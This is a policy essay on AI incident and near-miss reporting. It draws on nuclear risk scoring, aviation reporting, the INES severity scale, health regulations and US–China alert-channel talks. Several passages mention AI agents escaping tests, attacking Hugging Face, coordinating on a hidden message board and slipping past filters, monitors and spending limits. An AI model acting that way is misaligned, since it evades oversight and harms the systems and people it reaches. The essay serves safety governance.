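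Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply (the numbers here are invented). It has two backup generators, each with a 3% chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 5% chance that the crew cannot restore power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05, or 45 in a million, which makes the event a precursor. If one generator is already out for repair, the probability rises to 0.03 × 0.05, or 1.5 in a thousand, which makes the event a significant precursor. An observer outside the plant would see the same brief power cut in both cases.

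The corroded reactor lid that workers found at Davis-Besse in 2002 is the best example of a significant precursor. The NRC's analysts estimated that it raised the probability of core damage by about six in a thousand, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. Their estimate combined the damaged lid with a separate fault, and looking at either problem alone would have understated the danger. If the lid had burst, debris could have clogged the screens through which the emergency pumps draw water.

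The analysis came more than two years after the discovery. Reporting duties had not revealed the damage sooner, although boric acid had built up on the lid for years and rust kept clogging the filters of air monitors. In late 2001 the NRC wanted plants of this type inspected by the end of the year, but the operator persuaded it to wait until February. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and paid $28 million in a settlement with the US Justice Department. A score depends on the facts the company hands over, so AI regulators would need the logs as well as the company's description of an event.

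An AI regulator could calculate a rough version of the nuclear score. Developers already measure how often their filters and monitors fail in tests. If an agent has passed a filter and the monitor behind it misses one attempt in ten, the remaining chance of an escape is about 10%. This estimate is much cruder than the nuclear one, because an attacker or a capable agent looks for weak spots, and whatever fooled one safeguard may fool the next. It would still help the regulator rank events and identify developers that rely on a single safeguard.

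### Whether near-miss reports prevent accidents

NASA admits that no one can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented. Much of the optimism about near-misses goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers often concluded that reducing small events would reduce disasters in proportion.

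The safety engineer Fred Manuele has criticised Heinrich's ratio at length, noting that nobody can find the records Heinrich used. The ratio also varies with the kind of hazard. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people after a tower was overfilled. The company had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, but preventing falls and cuts did not prevent the overfilling. Similarly, if a chatbot gave fewer wrong answers, that would not be evidence that its developer was less likely to lose the model's weights.

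The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, because it may rise when more things go wrong or when people trust the system more. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA welcomed a record year as a sign of trust. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a similar programme. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June, and lists seasonal effects, better safety and less reporting as possible causes.

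Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in 2000 that US airlines with more recorded non-fatal incidents had, if anything, lower passenger death rates. The evidence is weak because there were so few fatal crashes, but it counts against ranking companies as safer because they report less. In English hospitals, Howell and colleagues (2015) found no significant link between reporting rates and death rates.

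A regulator with two sources of reports can estimate how many near-misses it hasn't heard about. Suppose developers report 40 near-misses in a year, outsiders report 25, and 10 appear in both sets. Developers reported 10 of the 25 that outsiders saw, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all near-misses, the total is about 100, of which the regulator has heard of 55. The true total is higher if conspicuous events are more likely to appear in both sets. Comparing sources has been useful in aviation, where Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reaching the FAA.

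People can draw the wrong lesson from a near-miss even when it is reported. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. When the mission succeeded only through luck, they rated the manager about as highly as when it succeeded without needing luck, and much more highly than when it failed. In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, although the stated odds of damage were the same.

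This was a laboratory result, but the pair later found something similar in the industry with the best reporting. With Peter Madsen (2016), they studied accidents and near-misses at US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near-misses.

The wording of a report can change how people respond to a near-miss. In experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people who had escaped damage tended to take fewer precautions, but took more when the description stressed how nearly the disaster had happened. An AI report form should therefore include a question about what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed. Readers are less likely to relax if they read "A clerk happened to notice a transfer that no software would have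 stopped" than if they read "The agent's transfer did not go through."

Mandatory reporting may also work by making companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to notify state attorneys general of data breaches. It found that these laws reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Its author suggested that companies took more care because they expected to have to disclose any breach.

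### Why AI companies stay silent

Kolt and colleagues describe four reasons a developer might not report. A report may reveal commercial secrets, damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and its competitors may not be reporting either.

Such worries can undermine a voluntary system, as happened with US railroads. The US rail regulator copied the aviation model, with NASA again receiving the reports, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Some later withdrew because they thought the system ineffective. Having an independent body receive the reports was not enough to make companies want to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, where competition is fiercer and there are hardly any unions to negotiate protections for staff.

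AI developers have already had a case similar to the two approaches to Dulles. The breaches by Anthropic's models began in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but Anthropic disclosed them only after that attack. The causes may have differed, but if Anthropic had noticed its first breach immediately and had a confidential way to warn its competitors, OpenAI would have had a reason to check how well its test agents were isolated.

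### An independent receiver and legal protection

No AI body has a role like NASA's. The EU AI Office receives reports and can also fine the companies that send them. In California, developers report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general enforces the law, but the office's purpose is not to collect confidential accounts of mistakes. Wei and Heim mention US bills from 2024 that would have created or explored a voluntary system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would be a natural choice because it sets standards and does not regulate AI companies. They also note that regulators may avoid asking for reports that reflect badly on their own work, as the FAA's handling of the Dulles confusion illustrates.

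Kolt and colleagues proposed safe harbours, rules that shield a developer from liability arising from what it reports, together with penalties for false or negligent reports. Bond's complaint about pilots would apply here too, because a careless company could file a report after every breach and carry on as before. The FAA's conditions are a good starting point. A developer could escape a fine if the event was unintended and was reported promptly, but not if the developer had ignored an earlier warning about the same safeguard. Victims should still be able to sue, using evidence other than the report.

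Most existing protection is for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who disclose a serious danger, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States.

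These whistleblower laws help people who accuse an employer. They do much less for an engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet and wants to warn others, because the engineer would be reporting their own mistake. The aviation system was built for people in that position. AI workers need both kinds of protection, because a whistleblower law alone would bring in reports of misconduct but miss most honest errors.

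### Many operators with the same equipment

Removing names works in aviation because thousands of crews fly the same aircraft on the same routes. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so readers of a report about 1,200 agents sharing a hidden message board would know at once which company it came from. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to guess the developer, and suggest that governments receive the full version while competitors and outside experts get one without names.

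It may be better to collect reports from the businesses that use the models. Thousands of banks, hospitals and software companies run agents built on the same few systems, much as airlines once shared the same chart of the approach to Dulles. If an agent at one bank finds a way round a spending limit, every other customer of that model may have the same weakness. There are enough of these businesses for each to stay anonymous, and they compete on things other than AI safety. Their staff, like pilots, see the events happen.

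Developers can also exchange warnings directly. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. Kolt and colleagues suggested that developers commit to such a scheme by paying a deposit and getting it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. The deposit would have to be large, because one embarrassing report could cost a company more than losing a small one.

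The nuclear institute's experience suggests that an exchange also needs shared risk, limited competition and a regulator behind it. The institute's members had seen one company's accident threaten the whole industry. They mostly served separate regions, so they had little to gain from each other's troubles, and the NRC could step in if the institute was too lenient. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no regulator has comparable access to their sites. An exchange among them would probably handle technical weaknesses well, since each company wants to know which problems it might face next. It would be much less reliable for events that make one member look reckless, so those have to be reported to somebody outside the industry.

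## Grading AI events on an international severity scale

A regulator who receives a near-miss report has to decide whom else to notify and, eventually, what to tell the public. A severity scale, an agreed set of numbered levels for how serious an event is, can help with both decisions. If every country used the same levels, officials in Paris would know roughly how bad a level 3 event in Seoul was without studying the case.

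Warning other governments and informing the public can require different severity grades. Officials have to decide whom to warn within hours, on little evidence, and should warn when in doubt. The public needs an accurate grade that does not keep changing. Suppose an unknown person copies the weights of a dangerous model. Other governments should hear about it that night, because the thief could use the model anywhere. But the theft has not harmed anyone yet, and a high public grade based on what might follow could cause needless alarm. If one number has to serve both purposes, officials who want to avoid alarm will choose a low one, and other governments may never get the warning.

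### How the nuclear scale works

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. It has seven levels, plus a Level 0 for events without safety significance. Each level is meant to be about ten times as serious as the one below. Most of the examples here come from the IAEA's public leaflet, *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

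| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | Theft of a gauge containing a weak radioactive source |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: part of the emergency power supply failed |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989: a fire disabled safety systems |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999: workers received fatal doses |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979: severe damage to the reactor core |
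| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957: a tank of nuclear waste exploded |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), assessors judge each event on three criteria, and the highest result becomes its level:

- Harm to people and the environment covers the doses people received and how many people received them. For the worst accidents it is the amount of radioactive material released.
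- Damage to barriers and controls covers failures inside a large facility, such as a melted core that stays within its containment.
- Loss of defence in depth covers events in which safety measures failed but nothing harmful happened.

The manual grades large accidents by the amount of radioactive material released, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low. A grade based on doses alone would then understate how badly the plant had failed.

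The third criterion is the one that matters for near-misses. Most nuclear events harm nobody, and without this criterion nearly all of them would be at Level 0. Assessors look at which safety measures failed, how many remained and how bad the result could have been. The highest grade on this criterion is Level 3, and only events at facilities where an accident of Level 5 or higher was possible can receive it. Assessors may add one level, up to that limit, if a shared cause disabled several safeguards or if the event exposed poor procedures or a weak safety culture.

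The fire at Vandellòs released no radioactive material, damaged no fuel and contaminated nothing inside the plant, according to the Swedish plant operator OKG. It was still rated Level 3 because the plant had come close to an accident. The Forsmark event was rated Level 2 because a short circuit disrupted the power supply and only two of the four backup generators started.

*Residual risk*, a study on the website of a French anti-nuclear network, objected that a near-miss may be rated only Level 2. The objection is fair, since a reader who sees 2 out of 7 will probably not imagine a reactor that lost half its backup generators. But if the limit on near-miss ratings were higher, a fire that hurt nobody could rank above an accident that killed one person with radiation, which is Level 4. A scale with only one number has to mislead people about either how serious a near-miss was or how much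 harm an accident did.

### Using the grade to decide who must be told

The IAEA asks countries to share any event of Level 2 or above with each other, within 24 hours if possible, along with any event that attracts international interest. Sharing is voluntary. Level 1 would be too low a threshold, since the regulator ASN counts more than a hundred Level 1 events each year in France alone.

The manual also stresses that INES is only a communication tool and doesn't create any duty to report. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) explains why, drawing on countries where the grades had served other purposes. Some countries required operators to report only events of Level 1 and above, and some operators used their grades as a measure of performance. Both practices gave operators a reason to argue for a lower grade, and regulators were sometimes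 tempted to push for a higher one. People also spent a lot of time arguing over whether trivial events were Level 0 or Level 1.

The IAEA recommends that duties to report and emergency decisions not depend on the INES level. Assessors work out the level afterwards, when they know what happened, but an evacuation cannot wait for that.

An AI regulator should follow this advice. It can use a fixed list of reportable events to determine who must be told, without waiting for agreement on a grade. Assessors can then take days or weeks over the public grade without delaying the warning. Fines and the next step of a warning ladder should not depend on the grade either, because the developer would then have more reason to dispute it.

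### How Fukushima's grade rose

Japan graded the Fukushima Daiichi accident Level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake and tsunami struck the plant, then raised it to Level 5 on 18 March and Level 7 on 12 April. The last change reflected better estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped, most of it in March. In *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*, written for the American Nuclear Society in April, Merrifield (2011) reported that the change had increased fears abroad that things could get worse.

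The IAEA later reconstructed what officials could have known in the first days. The reactors had no cooling, which meant Level 3 for loss of defence in depth. The second criterion allowed any level from 0 to 5 because nobody knew whether the cores had melted, and the first allowed any level from 0 to 7 because nobody knew how much radioactive material had escaped. The correct rating was therefore a range from 3 to 7.

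The IAEA suggested that officials who are unsure how severe an event is call it "at least Level 3" and raise the minimum as they learn more. In this case, they could have said "at least Level 5" once it was clear that fuel had melted. This is better than a single number that looks final, but people may mistake the minimum for an estimate. Here, Level 3 was four levels too low, which is a factor of 10,000 on a scale where each level is ten times as severe as the one below. Giving the range from 3 to 7 would have been more honest, although the IAEA preferred a minimum for such uncertain cases.

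Early AI grades will have the same problem. In the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure of the July attack and OpenAI's finding about its own agents, nobody could have said whether a developer had lost control.

### Criticisms of INES and proposed repairs

Each country grades its own events, and the IAEA's guidance makes this the country's responsibility even when others are under pressure to comment. A government may therefore have to grade a failure that embarrasses it. *Residual risk* criticized most countries for supplying little or no information, and *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found severity levels for only 40% of the events in its database. The share was 74% for western Europe and 20% for North America, so a country may appear to have no high grades only because nobody published them.

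The same study tested whether each level is ten times as serious as the one below it. Across 72 graded events, financial damage increased by a factor of only about 2.7 per level. The radiation released increased by a factor of roughly 50 per level, on the study's fitted line. Damage at Level 3 and Level 4 was statistically indistinguishable, and Fukushima would have needed a level between 10 and 11 to fit the damage trend. The test is somewhat unfair, because INES isn't meant to measure financial damage, and an accident that causes little of it may still be dangerous. But it shows that people should not do arithmetic with the levels.

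The scale also stops at Level 7, so accidents of very different sizes get the same top rating. Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, put the boundary between Levels 6 and 7 at about 50,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity). He estimated that Fukushima released 1.6 million terabecquerels and Chernobyl 5.2 million, which are 32 and 104 times that amount. The boundary between Levels 6 and 7 is unreliable too. Kyshtym is rated Level 6, but estimates of its release run from 74,000 to 1.85 million terabecquerels (Smythe 2011, *Appendix*). Even the lowest is above his boundary for Level 7, and the highest is above his estimate for Fukushima.

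Smythe, a geophysicist, wanted to replace the upper levels with a continuous measure like the one for earthquakes:

magnitude = log₁₀(20 × terabecquerels released to the air)

This gives Fukushima 7.5 and Chernobyl 8.0, and the scale has no upper limit. He also proposed a separate intensity scale for the dose at a particular place, since one number can't describe both the size of an accident and its effect on a given town.

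Using a formula still requires judgement. Smythe put the release from Three Mile Island at 3.7 million terabecquerels, which makes it the second-worst accident on his list. Official estimates put the iodine-131 released there at less than 1 terabecquerel. Most of the rest was xenon and similar gases, which the body hardly absorbs, so INES is probably more accurate in grading the accident on its damaged core. The formula also cannot grade a near-miss such as Vandellòs, which released nothing, because zero has no logarithm.

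A continuous scale is not yet possible for AI because there is no unit for the size of an AI event comparable to the terabecquerel, which measures the radioactivity released in a nuclear accident. It would be easier to copy the practices of grading an event's size separately from its effects and publishing every grade.

### What an AI scale would have to cover

INES excludes military events and malicious acts. An AI scale with the same exclusions would not cover state-sponsored hackers' use of a coding agent for espionage, one of the most serious cases that Gomez and colleagues examined. They left intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours of an incident. International health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

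An AI scale also needs a rule on which country does the grading, because a developer in one country may run a model in a second and harm a company in a third. Under INES, when a radioactive package crosses borders, the country where people came to harm normally files the grade, but if only the packaging or paperwork failed, the country that sent the package does. An AI version could have the victim's country grade the harm and the developer's country grade how close the event came to something worse. The developer's country would be tempted to understate how close it came, but it has the best access to the logs.

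Governments have not yet agreed on numbered severity levels for AI events. Raman and colleagues noted that no common scale existed for intolerable risks, and chose not to recommend standard severity levels. Several partial substitutes exist, and they differ most in how they treat near-misses.

| Scale | Levels | Treatment of near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| INES | 0 to 7 | Same scale, up to Level 3 |
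| Gomez and colleagues | Five levels of harm; 4 is severe and 5 catastrophic | A separate check, which can lead to an "alert" |
| OECD definitions of 2024 | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster | Hazards, apart from events that did harm |
| Early CSET scale | Negligible, minor, moderate, severe, critical | Same grade as if the harm had happened |

Gomez and colleagues took their categories of harm from researchers at MIT, whose public catalogue, the AI Risk Repository, also has severity scales. Their assessors grade each category separately.

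The OECD's definitions form a rough severity scale, although the OECD didn't present them as one. A serious incident involves death or comparable harm, and a disaster overwhelms a community's ability to cope. The OECD designed its later reporting criteria for countries to adapt to their own laws, so two countries could report the same event on the same form and still disagree about how serious it was.

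Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used its five grades to label cases in a public database of AI incidents. It counted people who almost died the same way as people who did. This makes dangerous near-misses easy to notice, but a "critical" grade doesn't show whether anybody died. CSET's later framework labels near-misses separately.

A 2025 paper by Nguyen for The Future Society distinguishes AI incidents, emergencies and crises to help governments prepare for the worst cases. These categories could help a government decide when to call its ministers together, but they are too broad to rank the many events below an emergency.

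### One incident on two scales

An event from early 2026 shows how much a severity grade depends on the choice of scale. Moltbook, a platform where AI agents post and reply to each other, left its database exposed. Security researchers got in in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. Anyone with the tokens could have taken over other people's agents.

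Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 to 3 out of 5 but judged that it could have reached level 4 or 5 if attackers had used the tokens. This triggered an alert under their near-miss check.

No official body has graded the event with the INES criteria, which weren't written for AI, so this grading is only an illustration. On harm to people, the event would be Level 1 at most, because the people who got in meant no harm. The criterion on barriers does not apply, because it covers only large facilities, and the nearest AI equivalent would be a data centre that holds a powerful model's weights. On defence in depth, no safeguard kept outsiders from the tokens, and researchers found them before criminals did only by luck. That gives Level 3 if the worst plausible result was an accident with wide consequences, and Level 2 or less if the damage would have stayed local.

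| | Gomez scale (out of 5) | INES criteria, adapted (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that happened | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| Closeness to something worse | Not in the grade; separate alert | Up to 3 |
| Final grade | 2 to 3, with an alert | 3 if the worst case was widespread |

A grade of 3 means different things on the two scales. On the Gomez scale, it describes moderate harm to thousands of people whose data had leaked. On the nuclear scale, it is the highest grade a near-miss can get, and is based almost entirely on what might have happened. The Gomez scale goes up to 5 and the nuclear scale to 7, so a newspaper that printed both grades without these maximums would confuse its readers.

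If criminals had found the database first and used the tokens, the harm grade would have risen to 4 or 5 on the Gomez scale and probably to 5 or more on the nuclear one, although the platform's mistake would have been the same. The closeness grade would hardly have changed, so a regulator who wants to know how careless the company was should look at that grade.

It would therefore be best to publish two grades for each AI event, one for the harm it did and one for how close it came to something worse. Moltbook might be graded "harm 2, closeness 3", and a theft of model weights that nobody has used yet might be graded "harm 0, closeness 3". Officials could revise either grade without appearing to change their minds about the other. Two grades are harder to fit into a headline than one, but officials would no longer have to choose between hiding a near-miss and exaggerating it.

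### Psychological harm and manipulation

The level descriptions that Gomez and colleagues used fit injuries and financial losses better than distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, so the Grok images and the harm to chatbot users scored below level 4 in every category. Both cases scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine those scores.

Adding the categories would not solve this. If each level is ten times as serious as the last, as on the nuclear scale, three level 3 harms add up to 3,000, well short of the 10,000 that level 4 requires. Adding up victims has a much larger effect. If each image is a level 2 harm, worth 100, then 100 images make a level 4. At the peak rate of 6,700 images an hour, Grok's users would have produced that many in 54 seconds. Whether 100 such images are really as bad as one severe event is a question of values, and assessors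 should settle it openly and in advance. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that any such scale treats very different harms as comparable, and that the choice of threshold determines which of them get attention.

They also suggested adjusting the level for who is affected, since the same conversation can do much more damage to a child or somebody with psychosis. Developers already try to estimate users' ages and spot signs of mental illness, but they don't use these estimates to grade severity. A simple way to do this would be to follow INES, whose assessors can add one level for aggravating factors.

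When such harm is continuous, there is no single event to grade. Anthropic researchers who studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI's figures on users at risk measure something else, so the two companies' figures are not comparable. A regulator could require one definition and publish a quarterly grade based on the change in the rate, in addition to grading single events.

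Manipulation is harder still to grade, because it is difficult to show that anybody changed their mind. For large nuclear accidents, assessors use the amount of radioactive material released, because the doses depend on what people did afterwards. AI assessors could similarly grade an influence campaign on how much of its material reached people. For example, a Russian network of more than 280 websites planted false stories for AI companies to pick up in their training data, and an audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Assessors could combine that rate with the number of people who ask about the subjects. The result would still overstate the harm if the auditors asked leading questions or if few users believed the answers, so a high grade should prompt closer study before any government treats it as proof that opinions have shifted.

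## Getting rival states to report AI incidents to each other

After a serious AI event, the government of the country where it began may be the only one that can find out what caused it. That government will warn a rival only if it thinks staying silent would be worse for itself.

### What a warning costs and what it gains

Suppose an American model escapes from a test and reaches computers in China. If Washington reports the escape, Beijing learns that an American model can do this, which safeguard failed and perhaps how the evaluators run their tests. If the model was part of a military project, the report may expose that too. The model's developer may lose customers, and other governments may press it to stop work.

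But Chinese officials can disconnect machines that nobody in Washington can reach, if they know which ones to look for. Without an explanation, they may take the accident for an attack. If they later learn that Washington knew, they will put less trust in its next denial. A government that weighed all this would report when

benefit of reporting + chance of discovery × penalty for concealment > secrets lost + competitive cost

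In an example with invented numbers, an American company's agent breaks into the network of a Chinese port operator, and Chinese help in containing it would save $50 million. Without a warning, there is a 5% chance that Beijing retaliates for what it believes is an attack, at a cost of $2 billion, so a report that removes this risk is worth another $100 million. If someone instead stole a copy of a model's weights from an American laboratory, foreign help in tracing the copies would be worth only $40 million.

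| In millions of dollars | Break-in at the port | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of reporting | 150 | 40 |
| Chance of discovery × penalty | 40% × 400 = 160 | 5% × 400 = 20 |
| Total in favour of reporting | 310 | 60 |
| Secrets lost + competitive cost | 120 + 100 = 220 | 120 + 100 = 220 |
| Decision | Report | Stay silent |

A state would gain from reporting the theft only if the chance of discovery exceeded 45%. No government calculates this way, and nobody can accurately value a secret weapons project. The comparison still suggests that states will need little persuasion to report events that the other side can see for itself and may misread.

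Another difficulty with reporting theft is that the rival may be the thief. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Washington would be unlikely to tell Beijing that a laboratory's model weights had been stolen if it suspected that Beijing had them.

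### Soviet accidents and the 1986 convention

The Soviet Union concealed some disasters for more than a decade. After a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in 1957, the contamination fell mostly inside the country, and the government admitted the accident only in 1989. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992. Both sites belonged to weapons programmes, so the government had military secrets to protect, and outsiders could prove little.

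Chernobyl was different because the wind carried the evidence abroad. The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm sounded at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. State television announced the accident at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. Part of the delay occurred because the plant's managers had at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact.

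Soviet leaders kept silent about the Chernobyl accident for less than three days, but this damaged their credibility for years. In May 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international system of prompt warnings, and in September governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, a state must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply further details, such as the size of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken.

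The convention sets no deadline in hours. It applies when radioactive material has been released or is likely to be, and may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. It therefore does not require states to report near-misses, though they may do so voluntarily. Spain, for example, had no obligation under it to warn France about the Vandellòs fire, which released no radioactive material.

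Even a radioactive release that crosses borders can go unexplained. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and most scientists who studied the pattern traced it to the Mayak complex in the southern Urals, where the Kyshtym tank had exploded. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The amounts over Europe were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that the duty to report did not apply.

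Limiting an AI rule to incidents that cross a border would do little to narrow it, because an agent with internet access can cross one in a second. Other states are also less certain to discover an AI incident than they were to detect the fallout at Forsmark. A break-in leaves traces in the victim's logs, but these may not show whose agent was responsible. Copied weights may leave no trace abroad.

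### What happens to countries that report disease

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, come closer to covering near-misses. A government has 48 hours to assess an unusual outbreak and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if it may become an international emergency. Four diseases always require a notice, even for a single case:

- smallpox
- polio caused by the wild virus
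- influenza in a human from a new subtype
- SARS

Officials must report any case on the always-notify list, so they cannot argue that it is not serious enough. For any other outbreak, they ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. They must give notice if at least two answers are yes, so the duty can begin before much harm has occurred.

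Countries that report disease outbreaks can lose trade and travel as a result. After a cholera epidemic in 1991, Peru lost about $770 million in trade and tourism, by one widely cited estimate. On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Within days, dozens of governments had barred travellers from southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at finding new variants. The International Health Regulations discourage excessive restrictions and require governments to justify the ones they impose, but nobody can fine a government that ignores these rules.

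Nobody can fine a government for failing to report. The WHO first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, missing the 24-hour deadline for a first reply under the International Health Regulations.

An AI agreement could borrow the short list of events that always require notice and the right to ask questions that must be answered by a deadline. It would also need a stronger promise not to penalize the state that reports. The closest AI equivalent of a travel ban would be a block on a company's services or tighter controls on chip sales. The two governments could agree not to base new restrictions on a report, while remaining free to act on evidence they found independently, much as US aviation regulators may act on evidence from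 outside a pilot's report. This would be hard to guarantee, since a US president cannot promise how Congress will respond to news of an escaped AI agent.

### The American proposal and the September summit

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted chip export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seemed to regard the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, as it had earlier talks on climate.

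On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described the proposal as a channel for communication and did not suggest a treaty. The US trade representative said chip export controls were excluded. China's account of the meeting mentioned AI but contained no response to the proposal.

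President Xi visited the White House later that week, and the leaders agreed to the channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. On 25 September the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. The Chinese version, published a day later, has "AI" instead of "SI". Both also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Neither text defines an incident, names an office or sets a deadline.

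The two names for the channel could cause trouble later. If "super intelligence" means only the most advanced models, an international incident caused by an ordinary chatbot might fall under the channel in Beijing's view but not in Washington's. The administration uses the term for AI in general, so it probably doesn't intend the narrower meaning, but the agreement should still state that the term covers all AI.

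### What Chinese officials and analysts want

On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, but that the UN should be the main channel for global rules (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Beijing has also placed the AI talks under its trade negotiations, and its commerce ministry described the September exchange as the first AI dialogue held within that mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

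More detail came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that September had been rushed and that the specifics would wait until November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests starting with a shared classification of risks, since the two sides cannot coordinate until they agree on what counts as a severe loss of control. The suggested agenda then covers which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. That last item goes beyond what Washington has publicly asked for and would add a real penalty for concealment to the inequality, though it is unclear whether Beijing would accept such a penalty for itself.

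Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, identifies an obstacle. If only "serious national security threats" require a notice, somebody has to decide what is serious, and China insists on reciprocity so that the United States cannot decide alone. Wang also connects the channel with an event that CNN reported on 18 September. According to CNN, a US military analyst's AI chatbot wrongly concluded in the spring that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless, and commanders called off the boarding.

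The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel, so the only evidence of a connection is the dates. If the account is accurate, the incident is also a hard case for any reporting rule. It was a near-miss, because a human caught the error before anyone was hurt. Reporting it would have exposed an intelligence method and an embarrassing mistake. Washington apparently did not report it, and China would have learned of it from journalists, who relied on four sources.

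Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the two sides do not need to trust each other before setting up such a channel, but only to accept that they share weaknesses. He wanted named contacts, an agreed classification of incidents and emergency procedures. This is a reasonable minimum, though even named contacts may not answer. The newspaper recalled that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

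### What November settled

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. He also said they were setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that joint efforts on AI governance were indispensable, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026).

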